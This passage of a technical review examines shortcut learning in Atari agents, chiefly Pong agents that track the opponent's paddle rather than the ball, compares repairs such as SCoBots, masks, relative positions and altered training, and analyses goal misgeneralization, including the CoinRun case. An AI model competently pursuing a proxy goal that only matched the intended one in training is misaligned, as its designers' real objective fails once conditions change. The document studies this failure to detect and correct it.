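Each relation $g_t$ has a weight $\alpha_{g_t}$, which is positive for relations the user wants to encourage, negative for those the user wants to discourage, and 0 for all others. The reward for progress towards the joey in Kangaroo came from the same idea.

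In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the height of the ball, to make successful shots more frequent early in training. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign such a reward needs if distances are positive.) A random player needed about 2,230 steps to earn a point, while an agent starting out with the extra reward needed about 820. They also observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, but they give no scores to support this.

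The result is plausible because an agent that lines up with the opponent is usually a few pixels away from the ball's height. It rarely loses a point because of this gap in the ordinary game, but with the extra reward, the gap lowers its reward at every step.

Such rewards can also introduce new faults. In Skiing, the team first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The team had to add a reward for speed to keep it moving. With both rewards, guided SCoBots averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for unguided SCoBots, −17,098 for random play and −4,336 for the reference human.

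### Scores on nine games

Delfosse and colleagues trained guided SCoBots, unguided SCoBots and pixel agents with PPO for 20 million frames, using three seeds for each kind of agent and game. These are the average scores:

| Game | Pixel agents | Unguided SCoBots | Guided SCoBots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,127 | 5,080 | 5,043 |
| Bowling | 102.2 | 106.6 | 137.4 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 |
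| Freeway | 33.6 | 32.8 | 32.9 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 |
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 |
| Tennis | −0.9 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots perform at least on par with pixel agents on every game. That conclusion is fair for the unguided agents, but the guided ones did clearly worse than pixel agents in Boxing.

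The comparison also favours SCoBots in two ways. First, they received nearly perfect object positions from memory, whereas the pixel agents had to learn to find the objects from the same 20 million frames. Second, the pixel agents did much better on an older version of the software without sticky actions, where they averaged 10,433 in Asterix and 20.9 in Pong. The scores show that a policy can play well through a readable bottleneck when someone supplies the object positions, but not that the bottleneck makes an agent stronger.

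Pruning also shortened training, which took an average of 7.6 hours for guided SCoBots, 12.5 hours for unguided SCoBots and 10.8 hours for pixel agents.

### What removing the opponent achieved

The unguided SCoBots had the same shortcut as the pixel agents, although every quantity they used had a name. Because the tree was readable, people could find the fault and remove it by pruning. The guided agents had to retrain from scratch without the opponent in their input. They played both standard Pong and NoEnemy, and their average of 17.5 on the standard game was no worse than before.

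The guided agent's success on NoEnemy was almost guaranteed. The opponent plays as usual in that version, and the agent never received the opponent's position, so its input and moves are the same in both versions. The useful finding is that an agent can learn to win at Pong without knowing where the opponent is.

LazyEnemy would be a better test of the repair, because it also changes the shots the agent faces. A guided agent that has learned to follow the ball in general should cope, but one that has learned only the standard opponent's shots could still fail. The paper's text does not give the guided agents' score on LazyEnemy.

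#### The opponent's position can be useful

Deleting the opponent removes the shortcut, but it also prevents the agent from using the opponent's position legitimately, to decide where to aim. The guided agents' scores show no sign of harm from this in standard Pong, probably because the opponent follows the ball so closely. An agent that has the ball's position gains very little from the opponent's, even for aiming.

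Against a less predictable opponent, such as a person or the randomly moving opponent in JAXtari, the agent could not infer from the ball's position which part of the court was open. An agent without the opponent in its input could still return the ball but not aim away from the other paddle. Rewarding the agent for staying near the ball avoids this problem because the opponent stays in the input, but it does not guarantee that the agent stops using the shortcut.

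#### Someone must know what to remove

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent after reading the tree, measuring how closely the opponent followed the ball, and testing agents on modified games. Without that work, a user would have had little reason to delete the opponent, which is one of only three moving objects in the game and looks more relevant than most of what the researchers pruned.

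Boxing shows a risk of pruning inputs by human judgement. The guided agents no longer received the previous positions of both boxers or the speed and velocity relations, so they had no information about movement. They scored 28 points lower than the unguided agents. The lack of movement information is only the most likely cause, because the team made several other changes to the input at the same time.

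In Tennis, the guided agents scored 0 with no variation, while the unguided agents averaged 2.4. The constant 0 may mean that the guided agents avoided playing points altogether, which would be another unintended strategy.

### Imperfect positions and missing relations

OCAtari gives SCoBots nearly perfect object positions, but positions extracted from camera or screen images would be less reliable. To simulate this, Delfosse and colleagues hid each object from the agent with a probability of 5% and added random errors to its position, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. This noticeably reduced the agents' performance only in Kangaroo.

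The test used the neural networks, before VIPER turned them into trees. The trees may be more fragile, because a tree compares one number at a time with a sharp threshold, while a network can average over several noisy numbers. The errors were also independent from one step to the next, whereas a real object detector might lose the ball for many frames in a row or confuse it with something else. According to the paper, object detectors that learn without labels can replace OCAtari when a trained agent plays, but the agent then performs worse.

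Noise also gives an agent a better reason to use the opponent. Suppose the agent's readings of the ball's height and the opponent's height are each off by about 3 pixels. The opponent's true height is typically about 4 pixels from the ball's, so using the opponent's height to estimate the ball's gives an error of about $\sqrt{4^2+3^2}=5$ pixels. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average of the two estimates gives the opponent about a quarter of the weight and is off by only 2.6 pixels. An agent with noisy readings would therefore play standard Pong slightly better by using both cues, but would play worse when the opponent stopped following the ball.

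Delfosse and colleagues also trained agents that received the objects but not the relations between them. Removing the relations clearly hurt the neural networks' performance only in Seaquest, but it hurt the decision trees' performance in six of the nine games. A network can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, whereas each test in one of these trees uses a single number. To decide whether the ball is above the paddle, a tree without the distance would have to divide the screen into bands and compare the two heights band by band. Covering the paddle's 156-pixel range of positions with 8-pixel bands would take about 20 bands, making the tree far harder to read.

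### Editing a policy without retraining

Kohler and colleagues argue that VIPER's trees can grow too large for a person to follow and that SCoBots need experts to restrict the search for rules. Their alternative, INTERPRETER, limits the number of endpoints in the tree and can test the difference between any two quantities, so nobody has to choose the relations. It ignores quantities that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong, and prints the finished tree as a short Python program. Copying a trained network takes a few minutes. Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat the original networks on six of eight Atari games.

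INTERPRETER can weight situations the same way VIPER does, but Kohler and colleagues found that this weighting made little difference on the original Atari Pong.

The Pong program printed by Kohler and colleagues averages 15.5 points and contains six conditions, only one of which involves the opponent. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that condition. Without further training, the edited program played standard Pong about as well as before and no longer did worse on LazyEnemy.

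This edit isolates the cause of the failure better than a comparison between guided and unguided SCoBots. Those agents were trained separately and differed in several inputs, whereas the two Pong programs differ only in whether they use the opponent's height, so that quantity must have caused the original program's trouble with LazyEnemy. The neural network the program came from may have worked differently.

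However, the program uses the opponent's height only while the ball is roughly in the left half of the screen. Rather than simply following the opponent, it then appears to move the agent's paddle down when the opponent is high and up when the opponent is low. This reading assumes that heights are measured from the top of the screen and that the action "LEFT" moves the paddle down, as the paper's questionnaire explains. When the ball is closer to the agent, the program uses only the ball and the agent's paddle. Kohler and colleagues also report that the distance between the ball and the agent's paddle is the most important quantity in their Pong tree. An agent can evidently depend on the opponent in more than one way, and even a small dependence can make it fail.

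The edit was easy because the ball's height nearly always equals the opponent's, so the old threshold still worked. Fixing other faults requires new behaviour. For Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues added a rule at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a certain diver is present. The edited program rescued at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The new rule overrides everything below it, including the rules for shooting and avoiding enemies, and Kohler and colleagues do not report in the text how this affected the score.

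#### Can people find the faults?

In a questionnaire, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, including INTERPRETER's programs and a version of SCoBots that printed a list of rules. Participants rated INTERPRETER's policies the easiest to understand and to check for their reasons. But the researchers told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and did not ask them to find the shortcut. The ratings show which policies looked readable, but not whether people can use them to detect a fault.

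*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that develops another kind of concept bottleneck for reinforcement learning, lists human studies as the most pressing next step. A useful study could give participants several Pong policies, only some of which rely on the opponent, and measure how often they identify the faulty ones.

### Later agents with readable concepts

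Researchers now also test newer object-centric agents on edited games. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, trained agents on 13 Atari games, including Pong, and tested them on HackAtari variations.

*GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) also aims to reduce the effort of defining concepts by hand. The paper points out that even "left of" means different things in different games. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the kangaroo is on the same floor, while in Seaquest a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. The agent starts with a general definition from a language model and adjusts it during training. Training uses PPO to improve the agent's score, and an additional term penalises straying too far from the original definition.

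A concept's name is therefore less reliable in GRAIL than in a SCoBot, where "vertical distance" is a formula that always means the same thing. GRAIL's "left of" can gradually come to mean whatever earns points, and Shindo and colleagues say that training on reward alone often produces concepts that make little sense. Their agent also combines its logical rules with a neural network that receives pixels. Deleting the opponent from the rules would not remove it from the image, so the network could still use the shortcut. They cite the Pong result as motivation but tested their agents on Kangaroo, Seaquest and Skiing.

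*Kintsugi* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates the kind of repair that Kohler and colleagues made by hand. Its policies consist of readable rules. After a failure, a language model proposes a change to one of these rules, and a separate program tests it. The change stays only if it does no harm on a set of protected cases and either improves performance on the problem cases or makes play more efficient without lowering success on them. In one example, an agent kept trying to put an object into a closed cabinet, and the accepted change made it open the cabinet first.

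Cao and colleagues worked with text-based household, shopping and crafting tasks and simulated robots, and did not test for shortcuts in Atari games. The edit to the Pong program would fit their procedure well, with LazyEnemy as the problem case and standard Pong as the protected case. But an agent that follows the opponent wins at standard Pong, so the language model would have no failure to repair until someone tested the agent on LazyEnemy.

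## Object masks, relative positions and changed training games

Deleting the opponent from a SCoBot's input worked because researchers already knew the opponent was the problem. A repair that doesn't need this knowledge would be more useful, since it might also protect against shortcuts nobody has found yet. Researchers have tried hiding the background, describing positions differently, starting from networks that already recognise objects, and training agents on altered games.

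### Hiding the background

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that masks everything on the screen except the objects. A detector draws a box around each object, and the agent's convolutional network receives the last four masked frames instead of the full ones. The detector only has to find the boxes, which OCAtari supplied in these experiments.

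Let $I(i,j)$ be the brightness of a pixel, and let $M(i,j)$ be 1 inside a box and 0 elsewhere. The masks come in four forms:

- Object masks keep the picture inside the boxes, $M(i,j)\,I(i,j)$, so the agent still sees each object's shape and shade of grey.
- Binary masks keep only $M(i,j)$, which turns every object into a white rectangle.
- Class masks give each rectangle a shade that stands for the kind of object it contains.
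- Planes put each kind of object in a binary image of its own. With the two paddles and the ball of Pong as three kinds, the agent receives 12 images instead of four.

Planes resemble the way some chess programs represent the board. They also build on *Investigating Simple Object Representations in Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Davidson, 2020), which added object information to existing deep learning agents.

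Binary masks, class masks and planes protect an agent against recolouring. If an experimenter paints the cars in Freeway black, their boxes stay the same, so the agent receives the same input and makes the same move, provided the detector still finds and classifies the repainted cars. Object masks protect less, because they hide changes to the background but not to the objects.

Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on 12 games for 40 million frames and tested them on altered versions without further training. Agents that saw object masks matched or beat agents that saw pixels on the original games, and they handled changes in appearance better. They were still vulnerable to changes in the rules, such as cars that behave differently in Freeway.

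#### Masked agents in Pong

The opponent's paddle is an object, so it stays visible in all four kinds of mask. Its height still follows the ball's, and an agent that lines up with it still wins at standard Pong. Masking therefore leaves the shortcut available, but most of the masked agents seem not to have depended on it. These are their scores, averaged over the middle half of the results, with the range of uncertainty in brackets:

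| Input | Standard Pong | LazyEnemy | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4.4 (−11 to 0) | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20.0 (20 to 20) | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11.3 (−2 to 20) | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8.3 (3 to 14) | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12.4 (−1 to 20) | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21.0 (−21 to −21) | −20.9 (−21 to −21) |

All four kinds of masked agent beat the lazy opponent on average, while the pixel agents lost to it. The ranking among the masks is much less certain. Each mask had only three training runs, and the wide ranges for binary masks and planes suggest that agents from some runs beat the lazy opponent easily and agents from others didn't. The team also switched off sticky actions during testing, so repeated games by the same agent may have been nearly identical. The team singles out planes for reducing the shortcut, although object masks scored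 highest.

When the opponent was hidden, the agents that received a list of object properties lost almost every point, so the opponent had probably disappeared from OCAtari's list too. This matters because OCAtari's memory extractor can keep reporting an object that is not on the screen, in which case the binary masks would still have shown the opponent.

Those list-based agents received clean positions for the ball and both paddles but still did worse on LazyEnemy than the pixel agents, which suggests that object-centric input alone is not enough to prevent shortcuts.

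#### Why masks might help

Blüml and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of the focus on objects and the convolutional network's tendency to pick up local patterns. At the key moment, when the ball bounces off the agent's paddle, the two are close together and the opponent is on the far side of the screen. The researchers also cite earlier work finding that visual networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract.

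But the pixel agents had the same kind of network, so a preference for local patterns can't explain the difference on its own. Pong also has very little background to hide. The ball, which is only a few pixels wide, may stand out better once everything around it is black. This would fit the experiment in which Neuwirth and Riley enlarged the ball and got a better agent, but nobody has tested the idea with masks.

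#### What the masks hide in River Raid

In River Raid, the player flies along a river and must avoid its banks. The banks are background, so the masks remove them. On the original game, masked agents scored between 7,939 and 8,160, about the same as the pixel agents' 7,849. On a variation with a different river layout, the pixel agents still scored 6,689, but the masked agents' scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932.

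The masked agents had apparently learned where the river goes by playing the same course many times, and Blüml and colleagues also suggest that an agent can do this. Hiding the background removed a cue that a good player needs, and the agents compensated by memorising the route, which is itself a shortcut. This shortcut was not visible in the standard game.

Masking therefore relies on a judgement that small moving things are relevant and scenery isn't, even though nobody has to identify a bad cue. That judgement suits Pong much better than River Raid.

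*Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, focuses on the planes, which it calls object channels. It reports that agents using them were substantially more robust in altered games and had competitive scores on the originals. Agents given both the channels and the raw pixels were also more robust than agents given pixels alone. The raw pixels include everything a mask would hide, so at least part of the benefit probably comes from making objects easier to find.

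### Object-centric agents on 15 games

Pong is a single, favourable example. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues' 2025 HackAtari study also tested object-centric agents, including SCoBots and agents with masked input, on a wider set of variations. SCoBots' performance fell by about 20% overall, and by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. They did much better than the pixel agents, but the performance of every type of object-centric agent fell sharply on most rule changes.

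Relative losses like these can make an agent look better than it is if it started with only a small lead over random play, as C51 did in Pong. A low percentage loss is convincing only if the agent also played the original game well, so every percentage should appear with the scores on both versions.

Training time also complicates the comparison, because the masked agents trained for 40 million frames and the pixel agents for 200 million. Shorter training usually means a lower starting score, which makes a small relative loss easier to achieve. It also gives an agent less time to adapt to the details of the standard game. Either effect could explain part of the masked agents' advantage in that study.

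The Pong scores in the table above don't have this weakness, since all the agents trained for 40 million frames and reached 21 points on the original game. They are better evidence that masks help, though only in Pong.

### Positions relative to the player

A list of object properties normally gives each position as a distance from the corner of the screen. A ball 28 pixels above the agent's paddle then has different coordinates depending on the paddle's height, and the network has to learn the same response again for each height. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* proposes measuring positions from an important object in the game, called the anchor. In most Atari games, the anchor is the object the player controls.

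For an object $i$ with position $p^i$ and velocity $v^i$, the agent receives

$$\Delta p^i = p^i - p^{\text{anchor}}, \qquad \Delta v^i = v^i - v^{\text{anchor}}$$

If the agent's paddle in Pong is at (140, 120) and the ball is at (100, 92), the ball's relative position is (−40, −28). Moving the whole picture down by 10 pixels adds 10 to both y-coordinates, so the relative position stays the same. The agent therefore makes the same move without needing to be trained to do so.

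The experiments compared relative and absolute object positions in a simple network with a fixed slot for each object and in a transformer, which accepts objects in any order and can relate any object to any other. Each agent trained on 13 games for 40 million frames, with five seeds. Relative positions raised the transformer's human-normalized score from 0.54 to 1.10 and the simple network's from 0.62 to 0.77, while pixel agents scored 0.69. A few games account for much of the transformer's gain, including Asterix, where its average score rose from 10,848 to 213,542.

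#### Results on HackAtari

For ten of the games, the team also tested the agents on one HackAtari variation each. In Pong, this was the hidden opponent:

| Agent | Loss across ten games | Standard Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | 13 | 14 |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 18 | −20 |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 18 | 18 |
| Simple network, absolute positions | 62% | 18 | −19 |
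| Pixels | 7% | 17 | 17 |

The improvement over absolute positions is large, but there is hardly any over pixels, because the pixel agents lost only 7% on these variations. They had lost far more in the 2025 study, so these ten changes were probably easier for them.

Pixel agents scored 17 in Pong here with or without a visible opponent. This is surprising because hiding the opponent in the SCoBot experiments reduced pixel agents to about the level of random play. With five seeds, the result here is unlikely to be due to chance. The masking experiments don't resolve the conflict, because Blüml and colleagues describe a collapse for pixel agents but give no score for them with the opponent hidden.

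The agents here trained for twice as many frames as the pixel agents in the SCoBot paper, and perhaps they learned to track the ball well enough to play when the opponent is missing. They could still fail on LazyEnemy, because an agent that uses both cues may rely on the ball when the opponent is missing but go to the wrong place when the opponent is visible and motionless. Agents that trained for 200 million frames did fail on LazyEnemy.

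The relative agents don't need to see the opponent, but their scores don't show whether a misleading opponent would fool them, because LazyEnemy was not among the ten variations.

There is also reason to doubt that relative positions prevent the shortcut in general. They give the agent its vertical distances from the ball and from the opponent as two separate numbers, but unguided SCoBots had both numbers and still learned to follow the opponent.

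#### What the average leaves out

The overall losses are averages of the middle half of the results, so a complete failure in one game barely affects them. In Ms. Pac-Man, the team moved the agents to the maze of the second level. The score of the transformer with relative positions fell from 2,449 to 214, a loss of about 91%, and that of the pixel agents fell from 3,907 to 466. OCAtari's list of objects doesn't include walls, so the transformer could only have memorized the first maze. The pixel agents could see the new walls but did little better.

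The measure of loss also favors weak agents. The transformer with absolute positions lost at Boxing by an average of 11 points both before and after the two boxers switched positions, so its measured loss on that game is zero even though it played badly both times.

Relative positions did help in some games where the modification changed more than the visuals. When all the cars in Freeway stood still, the agents with absolute positions dropped from 31 points to 8 and 0, while the agents with relative positions and the pixel agents stayed at 32.

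In a separate test, the team shifted the whole picture by a random amount. Pixel agents' scores in Pong fell from 17 to −19, while agents with relative positions kept their scores because subtracting one position from another cancels the shift. This robustness is useful, but the test can't show whether an agent depends on the link between the opponent and the ball, because the shift leaves that link intact.

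#### Choosing the anchor

Someone has to choose the anchor for each game. To test how much the choice matters, the team built a game called Tag, in which the agent chases a target among moving distractors. The transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor but 1.4 with a fixed landmark, about as few as with absolute positions.

Measuring positions from a fixed landmark protects against a shifted picture just as well as measuring them from the player, so this protection cannot explain the better scores. The agent benefits when positions are measured from something relevant to its decisions. Choosing the player's figure as the reference point is much easier than finding a hidden shortcut, but it still relies on human knowledge of the game.

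### Networks that already recognise objects

A pixel agent normally learns to see and to act at the same time, from the same rewards. Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*. They first train four networks, without any reward, on images from a million frames of random play. One network learns to pick out moving objects, two learn to locate key points on objects, and one learns to summarise the game's state.

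The team then freezes these networks, and the agent learns to use their outputs:

1. Each network processes the current frames, and a small trainable layer converts its output into a list of numbers $E_i$ of a standard length.
2. Another small network compares each $E_i$ with a summary of the current situation and gives it a weight $w_i$.
3. The weighted sum $\sum_i w_i E_i$ goes to a final network, which chooses the action.

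PPO trains only the layers that convert and weigh their inputs and select actions. The frozen networks are never trained on reward, so the agent can't tune them to the peculiarities of the standard game.

#### Pong and Breakout

The combined agent scored 21 on standard Pong and averaged 13.6 on LazyEnemy, with a spread of 6.4, so it kept about 81% of its lead over random play. Piccoli and colleagues compare the 13.6 with −12.6 for an ordinary pixel agent. *HackAtari* reports exactly the same pixel-agent score, so they apparently took it from there rather than training their own pixel agent for this test. If so, the two agents differ in their training as well as their networks, and the pixel agents in *HackAtari* had averaged only 16.0 on the standard game. The 26-point difference on LazyEnemy is still too large to dismiss.

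For Breakout, the team trained both kinds of agent and tested them on 25 colour combinations for the paddle and bricks. The combined agents averaged about 45 points and the ordinary ones about 13, while random play scored a little over 1. Piccoli and colleagues correctly describe this as more than three times better, but they leave out how far both kinds of agent fell from their scores on the standard colours. On those colours, the ordinary agent averages 404 points. The combined agent averaged 100 in its first version and 346 after a change to its training data, so it lost more than half of its points or nearly nine tenths, depending on the version.

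These results are also hard to reconcile with those of Beylier and colleagues, whose PPO agents played Breakout about as well as before when the bricks changed colour. The new tests also changed the paddle's colour, which may partly explain the difference.

A weakness of the method is that the frozen networks, although they avoid specialising in the reward, can still specialise in the images they were trained on. Random players rarely clear many bricks, so the training images did not cover the late stages of Breakout, and the networks represented those stages poorly. The team had to add images from expert play.

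Learning from images doesn't separate the opponent from the ball either, because their heights have a correlation of 99.6% in random play and diverge in almost no frames. The likely benefit is again that the ball becomes easier to use. A network that has learned to pick out moving objects should represent the ball clearly, which should make the agent less likely to rely on the opponent's position instead.

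#### Causal world models

Dillies and colleagues (2025) propose giving the agent a causal world model, which describes what makes each object move. In Pong, the ball's height causes the opponent to move. The opponent affects the ball only by hitting it, and while the ball travels towards the agent, its path depends on its own position and velocity. Unlike a correlation, a causal model can express this difference in direction.

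An agent that plans its moves with such a model should do well on LazyEnemy. It would calculate where the ball will arrive and move there, without using the opponent's position. The model's rule for the ball would still be right, even though its rule for the opponent would be wrong.

However, the benefit depends on how the agent uses the model. If the agent simply trains for reward in the model instead of the game, it can learn the same shortcut even when the model is perfectly accurate, because the simulated opponent follows the simulated ball as closely as the real opponent follows the real ball.

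### Training on altered games

Masks, relative positions and frozen networks leave the training game as it is, so the reward still barely distinguishes between following the ball and following the opponent. Altering the training game can change that. In the earlier example with the basket and the lamps, suppose the wrong lamp lights up in a share $p$ of the drops. Following the ball still earns 1 per drop, while following the lamp earns

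$$(1-p) - p = 1 - 2p$$

The difference is only 0.1 points per drop with $p = 0.05$, as before, but it rises to a full point with $p = 0.5$, where the lamp carries no information. A trainer could do something similar in Pong by making the opponent stand still or move at random in a large share of the games.

This approach doesn't require an interpretable agent, an object detector or a new kind of network. It also keeps the opponent on the screen, so the agent can still learn to aim away from it. A person needs some idea of what to vary, but can vary many things at once without knowing which of them the agent relies on.

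*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* describes a related form of training for simulated table football. The agents play against copies of themselves, and most training tables have a random selection of the rods in play. Because the opponent keeps learning and doesn't follow one fixed rule, its position should be a less reliable guide to the ball than the Pong opponent's. The team evaluated these agents only on the full game and did not test whether they relied on the opponent's position.

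#### Success on a training variation

The PPO agents trained on LazyEnemy learned to beat it comfortably. This did not require them to generalise to a new game, so their score is very little evidence of how they would play unseen variations. The original agents' scores on standard Pong turned out to be similarly poor evidence.

Training on a single altered game may lead an agent to rely on a new regularity instead of the old one. In LazyEnemy, the opponent waits at the height from which it hit the ball. An agent could learn to use this, for example by inferring a shot's angle from the positions of the waiting opponent and the ball. It would then beat the lazy opponent but make mistakes against one that moves. Training against a mixture of opponents makes such rules less useful, since few of them work against every opponent.

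Some altered games are also unsuitable for training. In Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts, the PPO agents probably never came across a reward. Blüml and colleagues, citing *HackAtari*, write that agents do equally well when they train on each variation. This is true for LazyEnemy, but not for that version of Kangaroo.

A fair test of this repair would judge agents on variations that they did not train on, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues recommend. The choice of these variations matters because many are similar. An agent that trained with the ball drifting to the left has had useful practice for a ball that drifts to the right. A more demanding test would train agents on opponents that stand still or move at random, then test them with the opponent hidden, the colours changed or the ball drifting. JAXtari has enough modifications of Pong for such an experiment and runs fast enough to repeat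 it with many seeds.

Even a good result there would apply only to the kinds of change tested. An agent may learn to ignore the opponent because the opponent was unreliable in training, but still depend on a wall or a colour that was the same in every version.

### How the repairs differ

The repairs work in different ways. Some remove a cue from the input, some describe the same scene differently, and some break the correlation that makes the cue useful:

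| Repair | How it works | What a person supplies | Score on LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the opponent from a SCoBot's input | removes a cue | the name of the bad cue | – |
| Replacing the opponent in a readable program | removes a cue | the name of the bad cue | about the same as on standard Pong |
| Object masks | remove the background | a way to find objects | 20 |
| Binary masks, class masks and planes | remove the background and re-describe the objects | a way to find objects, and for some their kinds | 8 to 12 |
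| Relative positions | re-describe the input | a way to find objects, and an anchor | – |
| Frozen pre-trained networks | re-describe the input | images that cover the whole game | 14 |
| Training on LazyEnemy | breaks the correlation | an idea of what to vary | 18, after practice on it |

Removing a cue is the only repair guaranteed to stop an agent from using it, because the agent can't use information it doesn't receive. The agent may still rely on other cues, and River Raid shows that removing the wrong thing can do harm. Masks leave the opponent in view, so in Pong they act like a new description of the scene. They can make the ball easier to use, but the opponent's position remains informative, which may be why some training runs avoided the shortcut and others apparently did not.

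If the correlation is broken during training, an agent that follows the opponent loses points while the algorithm can still correct it, and following the ball earns more. The extra reward that some SCoBots received for staying level with the ball has a similar effect. Changing the training games corrects an unnoticed shortcut only by luck, because at least one of the variations has to disturb it.

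## Whether the Pong agent has learned the wrong objective

The Darmstadt researchers describe the Pong shortcut in two ways. In the SCoBot paper, Delfosse and colleagues call it goal misalignment, meaning the agent optimises a side-goal that agrees with the intended goal in training but not in later tests. *HackAtari* equates shortcuts in reinforcement learning with goal misgeneralization and says that Pong agents learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. Blüml and colleagues also call the agents misaligned, but say that an agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height.

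An agent that aims to stay level with the opponent has the wrong goal, while one that uses the opponent to estimate the ball's position may have the right goal but estimate badly. Both miss the ball when the opponent stands still, so the low scores on LazyEnemy do not show which kind of agent was trained.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) contrast it with a capability failure, where the agent stops doing anything sensible. An agent whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly because it appears to optimise a different reward from the one it trained on.

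Their formal definition compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes through the new environment. Under one explanation, the agent is pursuing some reward $R$. Under the other, it is a "device" $d$, which follows a fixed rule for responding to what it observes:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

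The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy gets low reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. When a path led directly to the goal's former location, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that it came from a goal-directed agent. When a path wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible weights for the possible rewards are hard to choose.

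Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, offer a definition that applies to any learning system. It has three conditions for the new setting:

- The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour does not achieve that goal.
- Its behaviour does achieve some other goal.

Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task well would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. A model can meet these conditions without having desires or representing a goal internally. For their own examples, they also looked for a non-trivial task on which the model achieved a near-optimal score, because otherwise almost any behaviour could count as pursuing something.

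### CoinRun

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents cope with new levels. The player starts at the far left and must get past deadly obstacles to reach the only source of reward, a coin at the far right. A program can generate any number of levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them.

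Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, in which a coin worth 10 points always lay at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The SCoBot paper describes these agents as avoiding the coin, which is too strong, because the agents often ran into it by accident.

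These accidents make the raw success rate misleading. The 2023 paper *CoinRun* repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Shah and colleagues ran a more direct check by making the coin invisible. They trained agents with another algorithm, using ten seeds, and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. The agents earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible, though they should have done worse if they had been steering towards it.

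Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agents were pursuing instead. "Go to the right" and "go to the end wall" both fit the training levels, so the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and went through it every time, as an agent that moves right would.

PPO also trains a critic, a part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The policy, however, moved past the wall, so even in the standard example it is hard to name one objective that describes the whole agent.

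### The argument for Pong

The case for calling the Pong failure goal misgeneralization needs four premises:

1. The reward matches what the designers wanted.
2. The agent does well in training and badly on the variation.
3. The agent still has the capabilities needed to play the variation well.
4. Its behaviour on the variation is the competent pursuit of some other goal.

The premise about reward holds because Pong gives points for getting the ball past the opponent, which is what the designers wanted the agent to do. The scores also support the premise about performance, since PPO agents fell from 16.0 on standard Pong to −12.6 on LazyEnemy.

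#### Whether the capability survives

There is less evidence about capability. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on LazyEnemy from the start, and these agents learned to win, but this shows only that the game is learnable. To count as capable under Shah and colleagues' definition, the original agents would have to learn it much faster than new ones. A researcher could test this by training the original agents briefly on LazyEnemy and comparing their progress with that of agents starting from scratch. Delfosse and colleagues do not describe this comparison.

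The short Pong program of Kohler and colleagues comes closer to meeting the condition, because a single edit repaired it. Shah and colleagues treat direct changes to a model's parameters as tuning in one of their simple examples, so this program probably counts as capable, though the network behind it may not.

Langosco and colleagues give a further reason for doubt, arguing that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough for agents to learn robust capabilities, since they otherwise tend to memorise action sequences that fail when conditions change. CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 levels, whereas Pong agents played one game against one opponent. Sticky actions make exact memorisation difficult in Pong, but they do not prepare an agent for unfamiliar shots.

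#### Whether the agent pursues another goal

The obvious candidate for a substitute goal is staying level with the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up with the frozen opponent is accurately doing what it did in training. This behaviour could count as a goal under Shah and colleagues' definition, whatever happens inside the network.

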